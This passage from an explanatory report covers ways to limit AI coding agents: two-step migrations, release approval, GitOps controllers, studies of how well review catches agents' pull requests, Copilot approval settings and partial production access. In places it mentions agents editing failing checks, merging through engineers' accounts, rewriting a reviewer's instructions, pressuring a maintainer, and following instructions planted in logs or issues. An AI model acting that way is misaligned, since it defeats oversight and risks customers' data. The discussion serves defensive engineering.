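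The blank default makes the mistake harder to notice. Without it, the second command would fail on a table that already has customers, because the new column would have no value for them. In a database such as PostgreSQL, which can run both commands in one transaction, that failure would also undo the deletion. With the default, both commands succeed, and the deletion becomes permanent when the transaction commits. The team can still load a backup into a separate database and copy the surnames back by customer number. This preserves orders placed since the backup, but any surnames entered after it are lost.

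The agent should have used a single command that widens the existing column and keeps its contents. Teams can't count on every author to do this, so many require a *two-step migration* whenever a column has to be replaced. The first pull request adds the new column under another name, such as `surname_long`, and copies the surnames into it. The shop's code then reads the new column but writes to both, so the old one stays current. A later pull request deletes the old column once the new one has worked in production for a few weeks.

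If the agent forgets to copy the surnames, customers' names still disappear from the site. But the old column keeps them, and one command can restore them. The rule requires a second review, leaves some duplicate data, and relies on someone remembering to delete the old column later. A program can easily check the rule by searching new migrations for commands that delete columns. The team should keep that program somewhere the agent's branch can't change it, or the agent may edit the check when it fails.

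A test on a copy of the production database would have revealed the loss before the release if it had counted the surnames that weren't blank, which fell from 80,000 to zero. A test that only counted customers would have passed, because there were 80,000 both before and after the migration. With Replit's trial on a migrated copy, the user has to notice such a loss, whereas an automated count detects it even if nobody looks at the customer list.

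Running this test before the merge brings back the earlier problem, because unreviewed code would handle real customers' records. The shop can replace the surnames in the copy with random letters, since the test only counts them. It can also run the job on a machine that can't reach production or the internet.

### Approving the release separately

If the shop had listed reviewers for its "production" environment, this second gate could also have saved the surnames, because the release job would have paused before reading the password. According to GitHub's *Reviewing deployments*, a reviewer then gets a notification and chooses "Approve and deploy", which lets the job continue once it passes any other rules, or "Reject", which makes the workflow fail.

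However, a release reviewer who assumes that the earlier reviewer read the migration carefully may approve the release without opening it. Release approval works better if the pipeline first tests the migration on a copy of the database and shows the result. A reviewer who sees "Surnames: 80,000 before, 0 after" is unlikely to approve the release by accident. The wait for approval also gives the team time to take a fresh backup and choose an hour when few customers are ordering.

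Release review matters more where administrators let Copilot's approval count toward the approvals a pull request needs. GitHub leaves this option off by default. If it is on and one approval is enough, the release reviewer may be the only person other than the requester to look at a change before it reaches customers.

GitHub can also hold back a release automatically. A wait timer delays it by up to 30 days, and an outside service, such as a monitoring system, can withhold approval. A delay helps only if it is used to check the release, for example by rehearsing it in staging with realistic data.

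Small companies may not be able to use these gates. On GitHub's Free, Pro and Team plans, required reviewers and wait timers work only in public repositories. A company with private code on one of those plans can have a person start each release instead of releasing automatically, but GitHub will provide the password without waiting for a reviewer to approve.

GitHub doesn't isolate jobs in containers when they run on a team's own machines, even if they use an environment. If a release job leaves the production password on such a machine, a later test job may be able to read it. Using separate machines for tests and releases avoids this.

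### Controllers that fetch merged changes

Even when releases require approval, the production password is still stored where the pipeline can use it. Some teams remove it by running a *controller*, a program inside production that regularly checks the repository, compares the released version with what is running, and applies any difference. Engineers usually call this approach GitOps. Argo CD and Flux are two widely used controllers for Kubernetes, a system for running software across many servers.

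With a controller, the pipeline still tests the surname fix, packages the new version of the shop's software, and uploads the package to a store, but it stops there. A file in the repository names the version that production should run, and merging a change to that file releases the new version. The controller detects the change, downloads the package, runs the migration with a database password that exists only inside production, and starts the new version. The controller needs permission to read the repository and the package store, but neither the agent nor the pipeline needs a key to production.

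The agent in the earlier example would then have found no `DATABASE_URL` to copy into its test workflow. An attacker who took over a pipeline job would also have no production password to steal, which matters because GitHub's roadmap describes pipelines as a growing target.

Anyone who can change what the deployment controller reads can still change what runs in production. Many pipelines write the new version number directly to the repository, without a pull request, to save a manual step. A pipeline with that permission can release code that nobody has reviewed, so the file that holds the version number needs the same branch protection as the code. The package store needs protection too, because someone who can replace a package there can change what production runs without touching the repository.

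A controller also doesn't make a merged change safer. It would run the surname migration within minutes of the merge unless the team has set it to wait for approval. Teams can set some controllers to reverse changes made directly to the servers, which limits the damage from an agent that reaches them another way. But a controller can't restore deleted surnames, because the repository describes the database's structure and doesn't contain the customers' data.

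## How much review before merging catches

In the surname example, a colleague approved a three-line migration that emptied a column, and every later step worked as designed. The third premise is that review stops enough changes like that one. Testing it requires the catch rate (*r* in the earlier formula), the share of harmful changes that reviewers stop. The surest way to measure it would be to slip harmful changes into pull requests and count how many get through, much as Anthropic did with permission prompts. The large studies of agents' pull requests used GitHub's public records instead, which show what people merged, how quickly and after what comments, but not what reviewers noticed.

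### What merge rates measure

Most of the studies draw on AIDev, a public collection of pull requests that five coding agents opened on GitHub, mostly in 2025. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (Nachuma and Zibran, 2026) analysed 33,596 of them, all from repositories with at least 100 stars (bookmarks that suggest a project is popular). People had merged 71.5% and closed 21.6% without merging, and the other 6.9% were still open. The median time to a decision was less than an hour for pull requests from OpenAI's Codex, 9 hours for Devin's and 13 hours for Copilot's.

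Acceptance varied just as widely. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026) broke down the same pull requests by agent and task. People merged 82.6% of Codex's pull requests but only 43.0% of Copilot's. They merged 84% of documentation changes, 64% of bug fixes and 55% of attempts to make code faster.

These figures measure acceptance, not how much harm review catches. A team that merges every pull request unread has a merge rate of 100% but catches nothing harmful. A median decision time of under an hour may mean that Codex's changes were small and clear, that developers had read them before opening the pull request, or that nobody read them.

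Merge rates also depend on who is merging. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) covers files that describe servers and databases, like the Terraform files involved in the DataTalks.Club deletion. People merged 87.4% of pull requests with undisclosed agent involvement, compared with 78.9% of human ones. But within the same repository, after controlling for size, tool and month, they were 4 percentage points less likely to merge the undisclosed agent work. The agents' overall rate was probably higher because they worked more in repositories whose maintainers merge nearly everything.

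The number of rejected pull requests doesn't measure how much harm review catches either. Ehsani and colleagues examined why 600 sampled pull requests were rejected. In 228 of them (38%), no person had meaningfully engaged with the change before it closed. Another 142 duplicated other work, and 99 failed automated builds or tests. Only 34 were rejected because the code was wrong or incomplete.

For *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026), Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues inspected 717 pull requests by hand, including 353 that were rejected. They found a clear failure by the agent, such as a failing test or a comment that the change didn't work, in 126 of the rejections (35.7%). Another 110 were closed for workflow reasons, such as inactivity, and 117 showed no reason. The surname migration passes its tests, so only a person who reads the file and objects would stop it, and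 few of these rejections clearly record someone doing that.

### How often anyone reads the change

The other 364 pull requests in that sample were successful. Peralta and colleagues found no visible feedback or correction from a reviewer in 288 of them (79.1%), even though they had already excluded pull requests that only bots had reviewed. Reviewers asked for changes in 28 cases and added their own commits in another 28. Their requests and commits mostly dealt with missing tests, pipeline settings and house style, and less often with what the code did.

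*Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) cites earlier work in which 61.4% of agents' pull requests had no recorded human review. Some of these may still have been reviewed, because a person who reads a diff carefully and finds nothing wrong may leave no comment. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) compared agents' and people's pull requests in the same repositories. Agents' pull requests received a review slightly more often, about 71% of the time. But in 57.6% of those reviewed, every reviewer was another AI tool, and only 8.1% had purely human review.

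*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) tracked public repositories and found that in mid-2025, more than half of the agent-written pull requests that people merged had no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen towards 14%, about the same as for human-written pull requests.

But much of that review came from the person who had asked for the work. In the same study, the developer who started the agent was the only person to review 40.1% of agents' pull requests, while 21.5% of human pull requests had no independent reviewer. Agents' work gets more independent review than people's if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, and less otherwise. Confining agents to pull requests allows the requester to be the only reviewer, but a developer who asked for a wider surname column and believes the migration makes that change is in a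 poor position to notice that it does something else.

*Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026) found a similar pattern in merging. The account that opened the pull request also merged it in 77.5% of merged agent work, compared with 57.6% of merged human work. Many agents open pull requests from the developer's account, so this doesn't mean that agents were merging their own changes. In the data behind *Collaborator or Assistant?* (2026), an automated account was listed as the approver of only 54 merged pull requests, or 0.24%. A person had already finished reviewing 33 of those, and the other 21 had no recorded review. So in 2025 a person nearly always made the decision to merge, but the records can't show how much of the change that person had read.

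Agarwal and colleagues also cite research in which individual reviewers approved more and commented less as they got used to agents. They treat this as conflicting with their own trend, but the two findings could both be true if more pull requests are getting a human review while each review becomes lighter.

### Faults found after merging

A fault that somebody repairs after the merge is one that review missed. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues looked for such faults in repositories with at least 500 stars. For each merged pull request, they searched for a later one that merged within 30 days, had the label "fix" and edited at least one of the same files. Human annotators and a language model then judged whether the later change repaired something the earlier one had introduced. A person rechecked 60 of the model's positive answers and found 54 correct.

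Of 4,505 merged agent pull requests, 203 (4.5%) needed such a fix within 30 days. Over a shared period, the rate was 3.68% for agents and 2.34% for people. Within the same repositories, the odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' work (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). About 70% of the fixes to agents' work came from the same agent that wrote the original pull request.

In July, Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026) reached a different result in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* They compared 2,275 merged agent pull requests with 2,275 human ones from the same Python repositories. To identify bugs, they searched for commits whose messages contained words such as "fix" or "crash", then traced the repaired lines back to the commit that introduced them. Agents' work introduced bugs slightly less often throughout, but the difference was mostly not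 statistically significant.

The method is weak. When other researchers tested it on known bugs, only 39% of the commits it flagged had caused one, and it missed a third of the commits that had. Errors on that scale could easily hide a moderate difference between agents and people. The finding that agents' merges need more repairs is based on better checking, but its confidence interval includes gaps much smaller than 1.62.

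The agents also differ in merge rates (Ehsani and colleagues), reviewer involvement (Peralta and colleagues) and later fixes (Takerngsaksiri and colleagues), as the table shows.

| Agent | Share merged | Merges in which a reviewer visibly intervened | Merges needing a fix within 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 82.6% | 1 of 167 | 5.5% |
| Cursor | 65.2% | 1 of 33 | 5.2% |
| Claude Code | 59.0% | 0 of 8 | 3.2% |
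| Devin | 53.8% | 25 of 107 | 3.7% |
| Copilot | 43.0% | 29 of 49 | 3.5% |

Reviewers intervened most often with Copilot and Devin, and those agents' merged pull requests needed fewer fixes than Codex's or Cursor's, as we would expect if review removes faults. This is only weak evidence, because the agents did different work for different projects, and Claude Code's row is based on very few cases. If review does remove faults, a high merge rate may partly reflect a lack of scrutiny.

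Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy (2026), in *Beyond Bug Fixes*, also found that a merge is poor evidence of quality. They ran a code analysis program on 1,210 merged bug fixes by agents and compared each project before and after the fix. Most of the new problems were untidy code that makes later mistakes more likely. Bugs were rarer but often severe.

None of these studies gives a catch rate, because they count the faults that got through, not the ones reviewers caught. They also don't track whether merged agent code caused outages or data loss. A "fix" may correct something as minor as a misplaced button, and many open-source projects are libraries with no customer database. Most of the agents date from 2025, and today's models are far more capable, so the fault rates have probably changed.

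The number of commits may still help reviewers decide where to look. Within a repository, a merge with ten times as many commits had 6.1 times the odds of later needing a fix, so a long series of revisions is a reason to reread the final version from the start. Overall, the other signals visible at merge time were almost the same for pull requests that later needed a fix and those that didn't.

### More pull requests for the same reviewers

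A reviewer who catches half of the harmful changes at ten pull requests a week may catch a smaller share at fifty. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes a mid-sized company whose managers ordered staff to double their output with AI. The review load doubled too, and AI review largely replaced human review because reviewers didn't have enough time.

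Each pull request may also take longer to review. In a study of 278,790 review conversations, cited in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds of review on AI-generated code than on human-written code.

AI reviewers are the usual remedy, but the best evidence on their effect is mixed. In *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, Xu, Medappa and Tunc (2026) treated the arrival of Copilot's review tool in 2025 as a natural experiment. Projects that adopted the tool handled human pull requests more efficiently, but they also received many more pull requests, and the workload grew for their maintainers (the people who decide what a project merges). Human contributions later declined, while the increase in bot pull requests persisted, and those pull requests took longer to review and merge.

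Surveys by companies that sell review tools report more favorable results. In a survey of 609 developers by one vendor, Qodo, 81% of those using AI review said quality had improved (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026, *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*). This is weak evidence because it records users' impressions and the vendor gains from a good result. Qodo also reported that 80% of pull requests got no human comment once AI review was turned on. This could mean the tool had dealt with everything worth mentioning, or that people had stopped reading the pull requests.

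Reviewers can face pressure from the model as well as strain from volume. In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute found that a model under test had pressured a software maintainer.

### What AI reviewers add

Copilot's review tool comments on a pull request and labels each comment as high, medium or low severity. GitHub says a review usually takes less than 30 seconds. GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting* reports that the tool accounted for more than one in five code reviews on the site.

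The case for automated review is strong. GitHub points out in a November post, reproduced in Releasebot's *GitHub Release Notes* (2026), that people can't read every line agents now produce. Automated review also gives developers who work alone a second check on their code. GitHub estimates that a review at the default level uses between $0.25 and $5 of AI credits, while fifteen minutes of an engineer's time cost $25 in the earlier example. An automated reviewer is also as thorough on the fiftieth pull request of the day as on the first. In Anthropic's experiment, the automated check stopped far more of the dangerous commands than the testers did, though it judged single commands, not whole diffs.

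There is less direct evidence on AI code review. Chowdhury and colleagues compared 281 pull requests that only AI tools had commented on with 1,176 that only people had commented on. Projects merged 45.2% of the AI-reviewed requests and 68.4% of the human-reviewed ones. They conclude that AI tools can't replace human reviewers, but their figures again measure how often projects accepted changes. The lower rate for AI-reviewed requests could mean that the tools found more faults, or that nobody at the project cared enough about the changes to look at them.

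The researchers also sorted the tools' comments on the 98 AI-reviewed pull requests that projects had closed without merging. On 59 of these pull requests, at most 30% of the comments raised a serious issue, such as a crash, a security flaw or a design problem. A developer who has to dismiss two trivial comments for every useful one may start dismissing them all. These tools, like the agents, have improved since 2025.

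A harder problem is that an AI coding agent and an AI reviewer may make the same mistakes. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, identified 2.83 million agent-written pull requests up to April 2026 and found an AI review on 248,641 of them (8.8%). When an AI tool reviewed code written by Copilot, the reviewer was also Copilot in 95.7% of cases. If a model tends to treat deleting and re-creating a column as a normal way to widen it, a reviewer built on a similar model may well approve the change. Copilot's reviewer uses its own mix of models, and GitHub's newest version combines several independent AI reviewers, which should reduce the number of shared mistakes.

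Two details of Copilot's reviewer matter more once its approval counts. It skips some files, including the ones that list a project's outside packages, so it won't catch an agent adding a dangerous package there. It also reads its instructions from the branch under review, so an agent can change those instructions in the same pull request as a migration, for example by adding "migrations in this folder are safe to run" to the project's instruction file. The agent might add that line in good faith, or because somebody planted it in an issue.

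### Settings that leave no human decision

Until September 2026, Copilot's reviewer could only comment. GitHub then let administrators count its approval towards the approvals a pull request needs. The feature is in public preview and off by default. An enterprise can forbid it throughout or leave the choice to its organizations, which can leave it to each repository. If someone pushes a new commit after Copilot approves, GitHub cancels the approval.

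Repository administrators can also choose the file paths for which Copilot's approvals count. The online shop could accept them for documentation but require a person to approve changes to migrations, workflow files and Copilot's own review instructions. Path limits work well when the dangerous changes would be in a known folder, but they don't help with a start-up task that deletes "old" customers, which could be in any ordinary file of the shop's code.

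Agent Merge, a separate feature, handles whatever is blocking a pull request. GitHub (2026) announced a public preview of it for the code editor VS Code in early September. According to GitHub, Agent Merge in the Copilot desktop app answers review comments, fixes failed checks, resolves conflicts with main and merges the pull request as soon as the repository's rules allow. The cloud version fixes checks and conflicts but doesn't answer review comments. It doesn't merge by itself, though a developer can combine it with GitHub's automatic merging and set it to start on every pull request they create.

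Neither feature removes the human decision alone. If a repository requires a person's approval, Agent Merge has to wait for it. If Copilot's approval counts but a developer still presses the merge button, that developer can look at the diff first. A change can go from an agent to production without any person deciding on it when all of these hold:

- The main branch requires no approvals, or requires one that Copilot may give for the files involved.
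- The automated checks start without a person's permission.
- Automatic merging or the app's Agent Merge is on.
- The release starts after the merge without an approver of its own.

A developer chose these settings and may have asked for the change, but did so before the code existed, so nobody has reviewed the migration itself. Without that review, the agent is no longer confined to pull requests in the sense used here.

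GitHub doesn't let Copilot's cloud agent approve its own pull requests, but Copilot's review tool is a separate feature and now fully reviews the agent's work. A team that relies on this rule should test whether Copilot's approval counts on a pull request that Copilot wrote. For an agent that works through a developer's account, such as Claude Code on a laptop, Copilot's approval counts as a teammate's would.

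A human approval can also cover code that no person has read. Suppose a colleague approves the surname fix and Agent Merge then adds a commit to resolve a conflict. Unless the team has set GitHub to cancel approvals when new commits are added, the colleague's approval still applies, and the new commit merges under it.

Agents can also get around review without any of these features. *Who Approved This?* (2026) examined a fintech startup where agents worked through the engineers' GitHub accounts. Transcripts of the agents' sessions showed them issuing commands to approve and merge pull requests. The paper notes that these commands don't show who made the decision, since an engineer may have read the change and told the agent to approve it. GitHub records the approval as the engineer's either way, so a team that later checks its records can't tell whether a person read the change. Giving an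 agent its own account, with no permission to merge, avoids this confusion.

GitHub advises users to "supplement Copilot's feedback with a human review" because the tool can miss problems and make mistakes. The same page explains how Copilot's approval can satisfy the approval rule. A team can follow the advice and still count Copilot's approval if it requires two approvals and lets Copilot supply only one, or if it limits Copilot's approval to files where a mistake would do little damage.

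### A calculation of missed changes

The number of harmful changes that a team can expect to merge each week is

pull requests per week × share that are dangerous × share of those that review misses.

These figures are invented for illustration. As in the earlier example, one pull request in 1,000 would destroy data. If the team handles 200 pull requests a week and reviewers miss half of the dangerous ones, it merges 200 × 0.001 × 0.5 = 0.1 harmful changes a week, or about five a year. Now suppose agents double the volume and the same reviewers, because they are hurried, miss 80%. The team also adds an AI reviewer that misses half, and its misses are unrelated to theirs.

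| Who reviews | Pull requests per week | Share missed | Harmful merges per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with enough time | 200 | 50% | 5 |
| The same people, hurried | 400 | 80% | 17 |
| AI only | 400 | 50% | 10 |
| AI and hurried people | 400 | 40% | 8 |
| AI, with people reading the riskiest tenth | 400 | 27.5% | 6 |

Doubling the volume of pull requests more than triples the harm, because reviewers also miss a larger share of harmful changes. Adding hurried human reviewers to the AI reviewer prevents only about two harmful merges a year and costs $10,000 a week, at $25 a review.

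In the last row, people read only 40 pull requests a week, which costs $1,000. We assume that those 40 contain nine in ten of the dangerous changes, and that people with time to read miss half of what the AI reviewer let through. A team could choose the 40 by looking for migrations, workflow files, changes to permissions and any command that deletes data. Not having people read the other 360 goes against GitHub's advice, and it works only if the team can tell in advance which pull requests are likely to be dangerous.

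The results depend heavily on whether the AI reviewer and the people make different mistakes. If both miss the same migrations, the second reviewer adds little.

The nearest measured figure is the 4.5% of agents' merges that needed a fix within 30 days. If one in 100 of those faults could destroy data, a team would merge 4.5 harmful changes in every 10,000 pull requests, close to the 5 in 10,000 that the first row implies. But the one in 100 is also a guess. A team can estimate it better by recording its own near misses, or by occasionally putting a harmless imitation of a dangerous migration in a pull request that cannot be released and checking whether anyone objects.

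## Reasons to give agents direct access, and partial forms of it

The fourth premise is that the harm confinement prevents outweighs the delay it adds and the work a confined agent can't do. Whether this holds depends on the task as well as the team. Waiting fifteen minutes for review is a minor delay for a new feature but a serious one while the shop's checkout is down, so the same team may reasonably confine its agent for one job and not for another.

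### What a confined agent cannot do

An agent confined to pull requests can't restart a server, because a restart isn't a change to a file. This can prolong an outage. Suppose an online shop's checkout stops working at 3 a.m. during a sale because a program has used up the server's memory. An agent that can read the server's metrics might find the cause in two minutes, and a restart would restore the checkout. But the agent can only propose a fix to the program, so the shop loses orders until somebody wakes up, reads the diff, merges it and waits for the release.

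Many repairs require engineers to run commands directly in production. They move traffic away from a failing data centre, stop a database query that has been running for an hour, or work through a recovery in which each command depends on the last, as GitLab's engineers did. In a talk published by IT Revolution, Google engineers describe many ordinary workdays when they needed to make a production change that nobody had predicted. A team that uses a controller can make some repairs through pull requests, such as changing the number of servers, which is then a line in a file, but stopping a query still requires a command.

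In an older account of its automation, Google argues that people don't usually react as fast as machines, so it makes little sense to have someone press a button each time traffic needs to be switched in a well-understood way. Google also acknowledges that automatic procedures sometimes make a bad situation worse, so it recommends limiting them to well-defined tasks.

An outage can also block the path from a pull request to production. Cloudflare, whose network many websites depend on, protects its own systems with its own products, and recognised that a network-wide failure could cut its engineers off from the tools they needed to repair it. A team that can reach production only through GitHub and a deployment pipeline can't release a fix while either is down.

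Other faults appear only with live data. For example, an order may fail because a customer's surname contains a character that nobody put in the test records. Riley (2026), in *Groundcover lets Claude and Codex hand production investigations to its own agent*, explains that a coding agent can work out from the code how a program should behave, but usually can't see what happens once the program is deployed. Without that evidence, the agent has to guess the cause and propose a fix on that basis.

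The last argument concerns the volume of code. In *AI in SRE*, Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues describe how Google uses AI in site reliability engineering (SRE), the work of keeping live services running. They argue that reviewers can't keep up with four to ten times as much code by reading it line by line, and that those who try get tired and approve everything. Fast merging also makes mistakes harder to undo. If the team merges 30 other changes before it notices a fault, going back to the last good version also removes any fixes among them.

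The review queue is a good reason to change how review works but a poor reason to give agents production credentials, because credentials let changes skip the queue without helping anyone review them. Google's own answer is to have people review designs and policies before the agent writes the code, and to keep the agent that writes code separate from the one that tests it.

### Who wants the access

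Some of the pressure for direct access comes from users who find separate development and production databases inconvenient. In the Replit thread *No longer a way to keep PROD and DEV databases in sync*, a customer who wanted the single database back accepted the reasons for having two, but found having both "a little annoying" during active development. Another user suggested giving the published app the development database's address, which would recreate the setup in which Lemkin lost his data.

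Pressure to give agents direct access also comes from companies short of reviewers. *Agentic coding needs governance below the model, Coder says* (Anthony, 2026) reports that one bank was receiving agents' code faster than its security and product reviewers could handle it. Josh Epstein, an executive at Coder, which sells development platforms, said that some companies were rushing ahead for fear of being late, and predicted big problems for them. In *How agentic coding strains enterprise software delivery* (Gayton, 2026), the chief executive of CloudBees, a software delivery company, blames regulations and internal policies for the practice of reading every line, which he says "just doesn't scale". Both men sell products to companies with this problem, and neither was asking for agents to hold production credentials.

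Vendors of agents for live systems come closest to asking for direct access. *AI agents take over incident command as alerts grow* (Stevens, 2026) describes a NeuBird product that puts an agent in charge of responding to outages and calls in people when it needs their judgement. NeuBird's president said some customers were getting millions of alerts a day, and one had 900 people in a chat channel for sorting incidents. He also said the agent could roll out a security patch in milliseconds to seconds, subject to the customer's approvals, while one large technology company used to take a week. Nobody can read a patch that quickly, so the customer would have to set those approvals beforehand as rules.

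LaunchDarkly sells *feature flags*, switches that turn parts of a live program on or off without a new release. It advertises that an operations agent can work with them "without an approval chain that breaks the agent's momentum". Flags are among the better candidates for direct access because turning a feature off is usually easy to reverse. But it can still do harm. If the shop's new checkout writes orders to a new table, switching back to the old checkout may hide orders that customers have just placed.

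Google has better evidence on speed than these vendors, though most of it concerns agents that only help people investigate. Google has enough incidents to run controlled comparisons. Giving the engineer on call an AI-written hypothesis about the cause reduced the average time to *mitigate* an incident (stop the harm, even if the underlying fault remains) by 10%. A second tool, which gathers the relevant measurements and looks for anomalies, reduced it by roughly 44% for the incidents it supports. Those incidents may be easier than the rest, and Papapanagiotou and colleagues don't say that this result came from a controlled comparison.

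Google also runs an agent called AI Operator, which repairs minor incidents on its own and asks for approval on critical ones. It has worked on thousands of incidents, but the paper gives no figure for the time it saved. The measured gains therefore came from faster diagnosis, which requires an agent to read production but not change it. A team can get much of that benefit while confining its agent to pull requests.

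### Two agents for live systems

AWS Ops Agent, which was called DevOps Agent until late 2026, investigates alarms in a customer's AWS account. According to AWS, it uses metrics, logs, code repositories and release pipelines, and maintains a map of how the customer's services depend on one another. It then proposes a cause and a plan to fix it.

The agent was originally meant only to read. In December 2025, AWS advised customers not to give it permission to change or delete resources. The agent gained "directed actions" on 25 August 2026, according to AWS's *What's new*. These are operations that a person explicitly asks it to perform, and those that create or modify anything are off by default.

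Takayama (2026) tested the feature three days later in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations*. An administrator first registers a role that sets the upper limit on the agent's permissions. The ready-made role allows almost every AWS operation except those that manage identities and credentials. When a person approves an action, AWS issues temporary credentials that cover only that operation on the approved resources, and only if the operation is on a list that AWS maintains. The agent refuses to delete servers, storage or database tables even if the role permits it and a person approves.

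Takayama broke a demonstration system in two ways. In the first case, the agent proposed restoring a missing firewall rule but couldn't do so because the operation wasn't on AWS's list. In the second, it proposed adding a missing network route and did so after someone clicked "Approve". Because of the list, somebody would have had to make the first repair by hand during a real outage, even though it was simple and the agent had diagnosed the problem correctly.

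Since 2 December, operators have been able to run a repair plan one stage at a time and roll back its changes, according to AWS's *Document history*. AWS has also published a design that needs no direct write access. The operations agent passes its findings to Amazon's coding agent Kiro, which edits the code and opens a pull request, and the pipeline releases the fix once a person approves it. When the fault is in the code, the main drawback is the time a person spends reviewing the fix, but this design can't restart a server.

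Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent does similar work on Microsoft's cloud with fewer fixed limits. According to Microsoft, it can run any command that a person could run through Azure's command-line tool. Its permissions determine which resources it can reach, and its *run mode* determines whether it asks before acting. In Review mode, the agent proposes each change to Azure infrastructure, and only users with the product's administrator role can approve it. In Autonomous mode, it makes the change and reports afterwards.

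In October 2025, Microsoft promised that by default the agent would never change Azure resources without a person's explicit approval. A new agent now starts in Review mode, but according to Microsoft, each incident response plan and scheduled task has its own mode, which starts as Autonomous. Microsoft recommends Review for production incidents, so a team that writes a plan for production outages has to change the default to follow that advice.

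Microsoft suggests watching the agent's proposals for two to four weeks, then switching to Autonomous mode for the kinds of proposal that the team consistently approves. As with Claude Code's prompts, a month of approvals could mean either that the team checked each proposal or that it had stopped reading them. A team would learn more by comparing each proposal with what its engineers went on to do.

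Permissions are the firmer limit. According to Microsoft, an agent with read-only permissions has to ask an administrator for temporary access before it can change anything, even when an autonomous plan started it.

### Partial access, from logs to emergencies

A team that wants some of these benefits can choose among several forms of access. The Google engineers in the IT Revolution talk rank the ways to change production by safety and require every change to use the safest one that will work. The same approach suits agents, which can start with the least access and get more only when a task requires it.

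Read access to logs and measurements restores most of an agent's ability to diagnose an outage. One of Google's systems intercepts an alert, searches logs and recent changes for about two minutes, and attaches its findings, with links to the evidence, before the alert reaches a person. A coding agent may not need its own login, because AWS (2026) lets assistants such as Claude and Kiro query its operations agent. The team should then check what the operations agent can change, since a confined agent that can instruct an unconfined one has a route into production.

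Logs also contain data that nobody meant to record. AWS warns that its audit log stores unrecognised fields in requests to the agent exactly as sent, including any passwords. Strangers can also write to logs. If a customer types an instruction into the surname field and the form rejects it, the logged error message may carry that instruction to the agent. An agent without a production credential can't follow an instruction to delete the database, but it might copy a malicious "fix" into a pull request.

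Replit's agent looks at live records through a **read replica**, which lets it find, for example, a customer whose surname breaks a form. This kind of access brings back the risk of disclosing private data. Since 5 August 2026, AWS customers have been able to let AWS's operations agent use every permission in AWS's general read-only policy, query stored data and decrypt it. These permissions don't let the agent change records, but an agent with all of them could read a great deal about a company's customers.

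The data can leak if the agent can also send it outside the company. In Azure's Review mode, the Approve button appears only for infrastructure changes. Microsoft notes that the agent can send emails, post to Teams and query outside data sources without approval unless the team adds its own controls. An agent that reads customers' records and then follows an instruction planted in a log could email those records to a stranger while the team believes it is approving everything the agent does. Restoring a backup would not undo the leak. The shop can reduce the risk by leaving addresses and payment details out of the replica and blocking the agent from contacting anyone outside the company. Google routes queries on such data through a proxy that limits which ones each user may run, and how many, so that nobody can copy the whole table.

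An agent can be given **a disposable copy of the database**, which it can change as well as read. For example, it can try three ways of repairing damaged orders, count the results and delete the copy. This suits migrations and data repairs particularly well because the agent can't alter the original. However, the copy contains the same private records as production, so they could still leak. Like a preview, it also needs test keys for email and payments. Somebody still has to apply the repair to the live database, where it may behave differently if customers have placed orders in the meantime.

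**Staged actions awaiting approval.** The agent prepares an exact command, and a separate system runs it after a person approves it. Google built such a system, called the Tool Proxy, for its engineers. An engineer who wants to stop a job in production sends the command to the proxy instead of the server. The proxy logs the request, checks that the engineer belongs to the right group, waits for someone in a second group to approve, runs the command and returns the output. The servers reject commands that arrive any other way, except in an emergency.

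Having a person approve each command lets agents perform restarts and other operations that no file describes, while preserving separation of duties. It resembles a pull request for a single command, without the tests. However, the approver may be half asleep, and the command's effect is hard to predict. Google now requires any tool its agents use to offer a dry run, which reports what a command would do without doing it. An approver can distinguish "Restart 1 server" from "Restart 400 servers" much more easily in such a report than by reading the commands themselves.

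Railway says it deliberately left destructive actions out of an early experimental version of its interface for agents. It launched the successor, a remote MCP server, on 17 April, a week before the PocketOS deletion (Railway, 2026). The new server offered only seven tools. De Arkland, who explained the design, had already cut the list from nine and hoped to shorten it further. Railway's documentation now lists eleven tools, four of them for feature flags.

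Abdelwahab argued that an agent couldn't go rogue through this interface because the tools are predefined. But one of them, `railway-agent`, takes any request in plain language and passes it to Railway's own agent, so the number of tools is a poor measure of that risk. Railway's agent stages destructive changes for a user to review, and another tool, `accept-deploy`, puts staged changes into effect. Railway marks `accept-deploy` as destructive but relies on the calling program, such as Claude Code or Cursor, to ask the user. If the user has turned those prompts off, one agent could apparently request a change and then accept it.

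Railway's other limits, including short-lived tokens and a 48-hour delay on deleting volumes, don't rely on a prompt. A user who connects through the browser also chooses which projects the agent can reach. Railway says its command-line program instead reuses the developer's existing login. That login may well give the agent more access than the task needs.

**Short-lived, narrow credentials** let the agent act without waiting for a person each time, which is what the shop needed at 3 a.m. Papapanagiotou and colleagues rule out letting agents use their developers' standing logins. Each agent at Google has its own identity and receives permissions only when it needs them. A gateway checks each action, for example for an open incident and enough spare capacity, and limits how fast changes can spread. If the risk looks unusually high, the gateway sends the request to a person, even if the agent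 normally acts alone.

Partial access brings back the risk of any mistake that the permission allows. An agent with a token for restarting servers can restart the wrong one, or all of them in turn. AWS announced a service called Greenlight on 1 December 2026 to make such limits more precise. *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control* (Wheatley, 2026) describes how a company writes rules for its agents and AWS uses mathematical logic to prove that the agents can't break them. The argument for the service is that agents forever waiting for people defeat the purpose of automation. The proof covers a rule as the company wrote it, so if the rule allows deletions in staging and somebody has labelled a production disk "staging", the agent can delete the disk without breaking the rule.

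Engineers call **recorded emergency access** "break-glass" access, after the alarms behind glass panels. It permits almost anything for a short time, and the system records who used it and why. It restores every ability that confinement removed, along with every risk. Cloudflare had restricted its emergency routes to a handful of people with few tools, and concluded that this was too little during a large outage. It has since built backup ways to authorise access to 18 key services.

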